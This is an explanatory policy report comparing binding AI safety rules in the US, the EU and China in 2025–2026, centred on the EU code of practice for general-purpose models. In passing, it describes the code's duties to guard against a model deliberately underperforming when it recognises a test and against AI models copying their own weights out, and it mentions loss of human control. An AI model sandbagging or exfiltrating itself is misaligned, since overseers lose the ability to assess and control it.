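# Jurisdictions that kept or added binding AI safety rules as the United States deregulated in 2025

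## The US shift of 2025 and the terms needed to compare countries

AI safety policy deals with serious harm from artificial intelligence: misuse (such as using AI to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid), accidents, and systems that escape their developers' control. Government measures range from voluntary pledges to laws with heavy fines. Until January 2025 the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had a modest federal requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump ended it on his first day back in office, and his administration later pressed other governments to regulate less. But the European Union, South Korea, China and some US states kept binding AI safety rules or added new ones.

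Some of those rules apply to the most powerful models and others barely do, so comparing them requires a few defined terms. It also requires an account of what the US federal government did in 2025, because its measures were of quite different kinds.

### What Washington changed

In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and a president can issue or revoke one without a vote in Congress. Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are, roughly, large general-purpose models that could cause serious harm if misused. The legal basis for this requirement was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over private industry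 for national defense.

A company had to report what it was training, how it protected the training process from attack, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and how it guarded the weights against theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and anything it had done to fix the problems they found. Until the government's standards agency wrote guidance on such tests, the company had to include any results it had on four dangers: easier access to biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of a model to influence events, and self-replication. The reporting provisions did not require a model to pass any test or give the government power to block a release.

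Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which lists 78 measures of the previous administration. The AI order is 59th, between an order on Covid-19 vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. The opening paragraphs justify the revocations by citing diversity programs, immigration and climate policy, and do not mention AI. The deregulatory turn, the shift of 2025 towards removing, delaying or forgoing AI rules, therefore began in Washington without any stated argument about AI.

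Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", set out the argument. Trump declared it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His advisers were to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might hinder that policy. The agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, and where this took time, to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two Biden-era memoranda, and the advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan.

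Vice President JD Vance presented the policy abroad on 11 February, at an international AI summit in Paris. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not about AI safety, the theme of an earlier summit in the series. He said that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and that he was glad to notice a "deregulatory flavor" in conversations at the conference. He invited other countries to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations", but also warned that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on US technology companies, which America "cannot and will not accept". He then criticized the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and its data protection regulation. The Los Angeles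 Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described the speech as a sign of a widening "three-way rift" over the technology.

Ten days after the speech, Trump sent his trade and finance officials a memorandum, the White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines* (2025), in which he promised tariffs and other responses wherever a foreign government used its "tax or regulatory structure" to burden American companies in a discriminatory or disproportionate way. It specifically targeted digital services taxes, including those of France, Italy, the United Kingdom and Canada. The memorandum mentions no AI law, but its wording is broad enough to cover a fine on an American developer under one. Officials must consider, among other factors, whether a regulation "could inhibit the growth or intended operation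 of United States companies". The memorandum also provides for a channel through which American businesses can report foreign rules that hurt them.

The action plan appeared on 23 July and is reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The first heading in its first chapter is "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". The budget office was to work with all agencies to find and repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI. Agencies that fund AI were to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make it less effective, although the administration also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer protection and competition, was to review investigations it had opened under Biden. The State and Commerce Departments were to argue in international bodies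 for an approach to AI that favors innovation, because the administration thought too many of these bodies had pushed "burdensome regulations". Researchers at CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, read the plan as clearly deregulatory.

That reading is right about rules, but the plan still shows interest in dangerous models. It includes a research program on understanding and controlling the inner workings of AI systems, and government testing of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though the testing is to happen "in partnership with" the developers. The plan is firmer on biosecurity, where it calls for "enforcement mechanisms" in place of voluntary attestation, but the duty there falls on federally funded research institutions that order synthetic DNA. By then the administration had also turned the testing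 body, the US AI Safety Institute, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described this change as an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security, and found the federal approach still largely voluntary after a further order in June 2026.

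Trump renewed the trade threat more forcefully on 25 August, a month after the plan. He wrote on social media that digital taxes, digital services legislation and digital markets regulations were all designed to harm American technology, and he threatened the countries responsible with "substantial" tariffs and with export restrictions, as Butler (2025) reported for Euronews. The restrictions would have covered advanced technology and semiconductors, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025), a serious matter for any country whose AI industry depends on American chips. A European Commission spokeswoman answered the next day that the EU had a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on its own territory.

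### The claim under test

Democracies face many of the same pressures over AI. The same few companies lobby their governments, their finance ministers want the growth that AI could bring, and none wants to fall behind. If these pressures determine AI safety policy, it should weaken in all democracies at about the same time. Correlated political risk is the chance that when a political change weakens AI safety policy in one country, the same change happens in others.

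A hypothetical example shows why the correlation matters so much. Suppose five democracies have AI safety rules, and each has an even chance of gutting them within some period. If the five decisions are independent, the chance that all five countries gut their rules is one half to the fifth power, or about 3 percent. If a single political trend determines all five decisions, so that they all go the same way, the chance is 50 percent. An average of two and a half countries lose their rules in both cases, but in the second the world is far more likely to be left with no AI safety rules.

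Governments could retreat from AI regulation together because similar forces act on each of them, or because the United States pressures the others. Vance's speech and the tariff memorandum are direct evidence of US pressure, but not evidence that it worked. In a way they suggest the opposite, because an administration that threatens tariffs over foreign rules presumably expects those rules to stay in place unless it acts.

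A single exception is strong evidence against the claim that shared pressures settle the outcome everywhere. If a democracy feels the same pressures and keeps its rules, then something can outweigh them, and researchers can look for what it was. The weaker claim, that the pressures only make retreat more likely, is compatible with several exceptions. Testing it requires looking at all the countries, including the United Kingdom and Canada, which did draw back. One exception can also matter in practice, because developers sell the same models in many countries. A law that applies to every model sold in a large market binds developers wherever they have their offices, so one jurisdiction can maintain a minimum standard for others, provided that companies would rather comply than leave.

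None of this holds for a country that is an exception in name only. A legislature could pass an AI safety act that sets its threshold so high that no existing model reaches it, and suspend the fines for the first few years. No developer would have to change anything, so companies would have little reason to fight the act, and foreign governments would have little reason to threaten anyone over it. Its survival would therefore not be evidence that safety policy can withstand pressure.

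China and the US states fit the test awkwardly. China is not a democracy, so its actions cannot refute a claim about democracies, but its rules affect how much of the world's most advanced AI development falls under binding law. US states are a hard test because they are democracies in close contact with the politics that produced the federal shift, and the federal government has tried to override their laws. All of these cases count as divergence, meaning that a jurisdiction kept or added binding AI safety rules while the US federal government loosened its own.

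### What counts as a rule, and what counts as a frontier model

A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority can enforce with orders, fines or exclusion from the market. Soft law consists of guidelines, pledges and codes that carry no legal penalty of their own. A statute can still give a voluntary code legal effect, for instance by accepting that following the code is one way for a company to show it obeys the law.

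The line between binding rules and soft law is not always clear. In December 2026, the administration and AI company leaders agreed on deadlines under an accord with the frontier developers, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) noted, quoting the news site Semafor. Two months earlier, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, pointed out that the administration had not published its framework for AI models. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration required the developer Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models, so a government can compel a company to act without a general rule. Such arrangements still count as soft law, even if companies feel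 bound by them, because a company cannot look up an unpublished duty and officials can quietly drop an informal arrangement.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, so it is hard for a legislature to define in advance which ones a law will cover. A common solution is to use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as one multiplication. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other criteria, the reporting duty in Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, presumably because a much smaller model could be dangerous in that field.

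Training compute is a total number of operations, not a computer's speed. The order also required owners to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold for models. Real clusters never run at their theoretical maximum, so they would take longer.

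A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law covers a model, either automatically or under a presumption that the developer can contest by arguing that the model is harmless despite its size. Developers can measure training compute, and can estimate it before training begins, but it is only a proxy for what a model can do. As researchers learn to get the same ability from less compute, a fixed threshold misses models that legislators meant to cover, while growing training budgets bring more models above it. Which effect is larger needs to be checked for each law and each year.

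### Five questions for every jurisdiction

1. Did the jurisdiction adopt the rule before or after January 2025? An older rule may stay in force through inertia, since repeal takes work. A rule from after that date is a choice that a government made with the American position in full view. Adoption is also different from application: a legislature can pass a law in one year and have its duties begin two years later, and keeping to that timetable is then a decision too.

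2. Is the rule legally binding? The practical test is what happens to a developer that simply refuses, and who has the power to make it happen.

3. Does the rule cover any frontier model that already exists? A law on hiring software or on labels for AI-generated images may be binding, and useful, and leave the most capable models alone. A law with a threshold above every existing model covers nothing yet.

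4. Has an authority enforced it? Fines are the most visible sign, but formal requests for documents and orders to change a product count as well. Silence is hard to read. The companies may be complying, the regulator may be idle, or the law may still be in a grace period, a time after it takes effect during which penalties or investigations are suspended.

5. Has the rule survived attempts to weaken it? There must have been an attempt, whether by amendment, postponement, lawsuit or foreign threat. Legislatures often delay one part of a law and keep another, so the answer may differ from part to part.

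A rule that fails the second or third question is not a clear exception, whatever the other answers are, so the answers can't simply be added up into a score. The fourth and fifth questions take time to answer, so for a rule that took effect only in 2026, a blank is more a lack of evidence than a failure. The best evidence against the claim would be a rule that binds the developer of an existing frontier model in a democracy where powerful people tried and failed to get rid of it.

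## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models take effect, August 2025

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, before Trump returned to office, and the part that governs the most capable models took effect on 2 August 2025. The EU kept that date even though large technology companies, several EU governments and the US administration had all objected to the rules or asked for more time by that summer.

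Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. It bans some practices and sets requirements for high-risk systems, which are used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. For example, OpenAI's GPT models are general-purpose models, while a bank's customer service chatbot built on one of them is an AI system. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses training compute of more than 10^23 operations as a rough guide to which models count as general-purpose. The chapter's duties apply to any provider, usually the model's developer, that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

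### Duties on every provider

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives every provider four duties. A provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' decisions to reserve their works from data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content used for training, following the AI Office's template.

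Developers who release a model under a free and open-source license, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the two documentation duties. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk, so a developer can't avoid the safety rules by making a very capable model open source.

Apart from the copyright duty, these duties are about disclosure. A provider could meet all of them with a dangerous model, as long as it described the model accurately.

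### The 10^25 presumption and the extra duties above it

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. A model poses systemic risk under the Act if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes such capabilities once training compute passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's revoked order.

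A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, but must base the argument on its capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which lets it cover capable models that a fixed threshold would miss. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission must also amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

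Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. As the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out, they must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial (red-team) tests;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from developing the model, selling it or using it;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible remedies;
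- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The duty to mitigate makes this a stronger law than Biden's order, which only required reports.

The rule also covered existing frontier models from the start. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who wrote the EU's guidance on these duties named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. They had assumed that the duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but worried that the threshold would soon cover too many models, citing estimates that hundreds would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. A small regulator with hundreds of models to supervise may not supervise the dangerous ones well. The experts wanted the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than compute, or give providers a quick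 way to contest the presumption.

### The code of practice

Phrases such as "state of the art" and "adequate" leave unclear how long a developer's tests should last and who should run them. The Act addresses this through a code of practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they meet their duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters and twelve commitments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

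The Transparency chapter turns the documentation duties into a single form that a provider fills in for each model. The Copyright chapter deals mostly with how companies collect training data. For example, their web crawlers have to avoid sites known for publishing copyrighted works without permission (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). Both chapters are for all providers.

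The Safety and Security chapter contains ten of the twelve commitments and applies only to models with systemic risk. The chairs of its drafting groups were the researcher Matthias Samwald, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake. Researchers at CSET considered the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

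### One model from training to release

A company that has signed the code and is training a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold, must notify the Commission without delay. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also requires the company to approve a Safety and Security Framework, a document describing how it manages systemic risk, within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. If the company notifies the Commission on 1 September and plans to release the model on 1 December, it must approve the framework by 29 September. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days.

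The framework divides risks into tiers by what a model can do and describes the protections each tier requires. It also includes the company's forecast of when it will have a model above the highest tier any of its models has reached. During training, the company runs light, often automated tests at points chosen in advance, such as set amounts of compute.

Before releasing a model, the company must carry out a full assessment, starting by identifying the risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also search for others, such as threats to critical infrastructure or democratic processes. For each risk, it writes scenarios, such as a few people with some training in biology using the model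 to make a pathogen.

In the next step, analysis, the company gathers outside evidence, such as research papers and records of past incidents, and tests the model itself. Under the Future of Life Institute text, testers must get at least as much out of the model as a real attacker could, and must guard against the model recognizing a test and deliberately performing badly. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. For most risks, 20 business days counts as an appropriate time for testing. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words such as "moderate".

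Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the company searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The second applies if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". Any model that was on the market before the chapter's publication can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the full assessment, as long as the company knows the model well enough and there is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

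If the tests show that the model gives substantial help with the pathogen scenario, the company must apply its own acceptance criteria, with a safety margin in case the tests are weak or the safeguards fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the company cannot proceed as planned. It must add protections, repeat the assessment and, where necessary, hold the model back or restrict access. It might train the model to refuse certain biology questions, filter its answers and give the full version only to vetted laboratories. It must then check that these protections withstand attempts to get around them.

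The company sets the tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could find the same danger, reach different decisions and both comply with the code. However, the tiers must be measurable, at least one must lie above what the model can do, and the company must justify its criteria to the regulator.

A separate security commitment requires the company to protect the model's weights from thieves, including a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The company must also guard against insiders, including AI models that might try to copy themselves out. The measures include encryption, background checks and a register of every device that stores the weights. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

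Before the release on 1 December, the company writes a Safety and Security Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, any available reports from outside evaluators, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit a shorter interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later.

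The company can release the model on the day it submits the report, without waiting for approval. The AI Office may read the report's argument only after millions of people have started using the product. Under the chapter, companies assess their own models and document the assessment, and the regulator can intervene later.

After release, the company updates the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable, unless the model has not changed or a better one is about to replace it. It gives outside researchers free access for testing and may not retaliate when they publish their findings. It also submits a first report on any serious incident by a deadline that runs from the day it learns its model was involved: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for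 a death, and 15 for serious damage to health, property or the environment. It submits a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

### Drafting under pressure

The AI Office called for participants in July 2024 and appointed thirteen independent experts to write the code. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics, rights holders and civil society groups, joined the opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs in each round, which gave the companies that the rules would bind another way to influence the code.

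The experts published drafts on 14 November and 19 December 2024 and on 11 March 2025. The March version, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), had sixteen commitments for models with systemic risk, while the final text had ten. The drafters could have merged commitments, so the lower number does not prove that the code became weaker. The third draft contained no key performance indicators, the numerical targets that the Act suggests "as appropriate", and the experts warned readers not to expect any later. According to IAPP, industry groups mostly found the drafts too restrictive, while safety advocates thought the experts had deferred too much to the companies.

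The AI Office missed the Act's 2 May 2025 deadline for the voluntary code by ten weeks. An AI Office official told Euronews reporter Kroet (2025) that the Commission had received requests to extend the consultations. *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July* (Newman, 2025) reported that the Commission was aligning the code with its other guidelines and trying to win over the large AI companies "amid pressure from the US government". The two explanations are compatible, and American pressure may have contributed to the delay. The US Mission to the EU had openly criticized the code, although the official who spoke to Kroet saw no change in the attitude of American companies since Trump's return.

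The missing code gave opponents an argument for postponing the law itself. Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules* (2025) reported that by early July Google, Meta, the French developer Mistral, the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML and several EU governments had called for a delay. On 3 July, 46 chief executives from a group of European companies calling themselves "AI Champions" published a letter asking the EU to "stop the clock". The campaign is hard to describe as foreign, because European companies joined American ones in it.

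Their complaint had some merit. The Act's timetable would have given companies three months between the code and the start of their duties, but they got about three weeks. The duties had been law since 2024, however, and Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, rejected the companies' case a week after the letter. Under *Article 56*, as reproduced by Holistic AI, the Commission could also issue common rules itself if nobody finished an adequate code by 2 August. Companies that stalled the code to avoid detailed guidance therefore risked getting rules they had less chance to shape.

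In July 2025, the Commission answered that it would not pause the Act's legal deadlines. This was not certain beforehand, because the Commission's priorities had changed. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, pointed out that the code had to clarify a law from the previous Commission's term, while the current Commission was trying to simplify regulation and make Europe more competitive. Former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had urged this course in a 2024 report. The push to simplify later led to the AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission's refusal therefore applied to the August 2025 deadline and did not guarantee that later ones would stay the same.

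The experts' final text of the code of practice appeared on 10 July. On 1 August, the day before the duties began, the Commission confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

### Who signed and who refused

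Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 companies on the first list. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. Six are large American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs also signed. The other eleven are less known for developing models: Writer, ServiceNow, Pleias, Open Hippo, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave and AI Studio Delta. Which companies signed matters more than how many, because many of them will probably never train a model above the threshold, but three of the leading frontier developers are on the list. Mistral and Google both signed after asking for a delay.

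Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, it said it supported AI safety but objected to other parts of the rules as harmful to innovation and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Its choice is useful evidence of what companies disliked, because xAI accepted the longest and most demanding chapter and rejected the two that applied to everyone. It must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

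Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The European Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations and only shows how to meet existing ones. Meta has a point about the detail, since Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not mention independent outside evaluators, five random samples or a six-month reporting cycle. But a company that considers these excessive can decline to sign, as Meta did, and argue that a different approach satisfies the law.

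Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and all other Chinese developers are not on the Commission's list, although Chinese companies make the best models whose weights anyone can download. The Act's duties still apply to these developers if they place models on the EU market, but the AI Office has no commitments from them to monitor.

### What a signature changes in law

Signing the code gives a company an easier way to prove compliance. The European Commission concentrates on whether a signatory is following the code, and it must take the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In its guidance on signing, the Commission says it expects such companies to explain how their measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. They may also face more requests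 for information and for access to their models. In practice, the code is a standard of comparison even for companies that reject it. The American complaint therefore has some basis, since refusing to sign means more paperwork and closer scrutiny, but a company can still refuse and stay on the market.

Signing the code does not guarantee a company immunity. The safety chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, opens by stating that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A harmonized standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would protect companies more, because the law presumes that anyone who follows one is complying.

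A developer that has only pledged to use outside testing can drop the pledge if testing proves too slow, at risk only to its reputation. A signatory of the EU code may also withdraw at any time, and at least two companies on the August 2025 list, Accexible and AI Alignment Solutions, were no longer on it by September 2026. But a company that withdraws still has a binding duty to evaluate its model and reduce the model's risks, and the AI Office can ask what it is doing instead of following the code. The code itself is soft law, but developers that refuse to sign it have the same binding duty.

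The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for breaking that rule at 3 percent of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €300 billion could be fined up to €9 billion. The Commission can fine providers for breaching their duties and for withholding documents, giving misleading information or denying access to a model for evaluation.

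Providers of new models were legally required to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, obtain access to models, order recalls or impose these fines until 2 August 2026. A developer that ignored its duties therefore risked little from the Commission in the first year. The AI Office also promised not to fault signatories during that year for commitments they had not yet carried out, as long as they worked with it toward full compliance.

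Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The delay's practical effect is limited because leading developers replace their models within months, so most of the older models will no longer be frontier models by then.

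## China adds rules on labelling, security and companion services, 2025–2026

China had no general AI law when the EU's duties took effect in August 2025, and still had none in November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). It is nevertheless stricter than the EU in one respect, because a company needs government clearance before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. Since January 2025 the government has added labelling rules for AI-generated content, higher fines for security failures and duties for companion chatbots. These binding rules mostly concern the content of a model's output and its effect on users. China addresses catastrophic misuse and loss of human control mainly in documents that carry no penalty.

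### Statutes, measures and standards

The penalties come mostly from the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and the Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which all predate today's chatbots. Under these statutes, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and censor, writes binding "measures" for one technology at a time, usually with other ministries. Its measures on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, and those on deepfakes and on generative AI in 2023. Agencies can write such measures in months, without a vote in the legislature.

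Technical standards provide the details of the rules. National standards prefixed GB are mandatory, while those prefixed GB/T are only recommended, although officials can still use them to judge whether a company has done enough to comply. Many of the AI standards come from TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance.

### How a chatbot gets clearance

The measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice describes nearly every public chatbot, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the CAC.

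A company in China that has trained a new chatbot first assesses itself or hires an outside firm to do so. TC260 set out the assessment method in a technical document in February 2024, and a recommended national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, the company draws at least 4,000 items at random from its training data and has people read them. At least 96 percent must be acceptable.

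The document defines "acceptable" with a list of 31 risks. Eight are violations of what it calls core socialist values, such as incitement to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial wrongs such as theft of trade secrets, and seven the rights of individuals, such as privacy and reputation. The last two concern accuracy and reliability in sensitive uses such as medical advice.

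Next the company tests the chatbot's answers. It writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, which must answer at least 90 percent acceptably. The company also needs a set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer, and it tests the model on at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything sensitive.

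The company sends its assessment to the CAC's Shanghai office, along with its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its instructions to the people who labeled its training data. Local officials check the papers, test the model and pass the case to the CAC in Beijing. If the CAC agrees, the service gets a filing number, which the company must display to users. A business that only builds an app on someone else's filed model goes through a simpler registration with the local office.

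The filing procedure works as a license, although its name suggests only giving notice. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* describes it as a formal registry system. The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later.

Unlike a developer in the EU, a Chinese developer must wait for officials to test its model before offering it to the public. The procedure has no compute threshold, so it covers every leading Chinese chatbot. However, it applies only to services for the mainland public, while the EU's duties apply to the model itself. A company that develops a powerful model needs no filing in China if it uses the model only internally or serves only customers abroad.

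### Visible and hidden labels

The filing system predates Trump's return to office, so keeping it required no new decision. The CAC and three other agencies issued the labelling measures in final form in March 2025, and the measures took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a mandatory national (GB) standard.

AI services must add a visible label to content that could confuse or mislead the public. The text of an image label must be at least 5 percent as tall as the image's shortest side, and a video label must stay on screen for at least two seconds. For audio, a service can use a spoken notice or tones that spell "AI" in Morse code. Services must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata (information stored with the file) that identifies the content as AI-generated and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number.

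Platforms that distribute content must check it for the hidden label. If they find one, they must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find none, they must mark the content as possibly AI-generated when the user declares that AI made it, or as suspected AI-generated when they only detect traces of AI. A service may provide content without a visible label if a user asks, but it must set out the user's responsibilities and keep a record for at least six months. The measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

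These labelling duties are binding, were adopted after January 2025, and apply to all Chinese models, including the most capable. They help against fraud, impersonation and fake news, but a label doesn't stop a model from explaining how to grow a pathogen, and the person who asked already knows that the answer came from AI.

### An AI article and higher fines

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, and the amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. It gave AI its own article in a national statute on security for the first time. Under the article, the state is to support AI research and the building of data and computing resources, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article places no obligations on developers.

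The penalties have more practical effect. The amendment raised the highest fine for failing to protect a network from 1 million yuan to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious cases, such as an attack that disables the main functions of critical infrastructure. The same maximum now applies to companies that let banned content spread with particularly serious results. Regulators can also fine a company for its first failure to protect its network, whereas before they had to wait until it ignored a warning or caused harm.

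The new maximum fine is still less than a tenth of what the EU can impose on even a small provider of general-purpose models. But Chinese companies probably fear fines less than the CAC's power to suspend their services or have app stores remove them.

### Companion services, agents and avatars

The most developed of the 2026 rules concern chatbots that act as friends, partners or confidants. The CAC published a draft in December 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft mainly covered services to the public in mainland China and left out companies' internal tools and products for users abroad. Services would have had to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use, have a human employee take over when a user spoke of suicide, and get a guardian's consent before a minor could use them for emotional companionship.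 Those with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users would have needed a security assessment.

The CAC and four other agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, as the law firm Latham & Watkins reported, and the measures took effect on 15 July. Article 9 imposes an organizational requirement on providers, according to Digital Policy Alert. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security, the public interest and the protection of individuals among the stated aims. The rules are binding and address a real harm, emotional dependence on a machine, and they would apply equally to a small, weak model that was good at flattery.

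The guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, come closer to the concerns of the EU's safety chapter. The CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued them on 8 May 2026 to promote agents as well as regulate them, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Developers are to improve their ability to detect improper behavior by an agent, intervene, block it and recover from it, while users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines also name "operational loss of control" as a risk, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported. The text is final but counts as soft law, because it is a policy document and sets no penalty of its own. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI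 agents*, the guidelines are the first sign that China now treats agents as future digital infrastructure rather than as another application of language models.

The avatar rules are only a draft. They cover "digital humans", which Li (2026) describes in China Daily as virtual figures that simulate human appearance and behavior, whether copied from a real person or generated entirely by an algorithm. Providers would need security assessments and would have to file their algorithms, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*. The CAC took comments from 3 April to 6 May 2026, and Digital Policy Alert recorded no adoption after the consultation closed.

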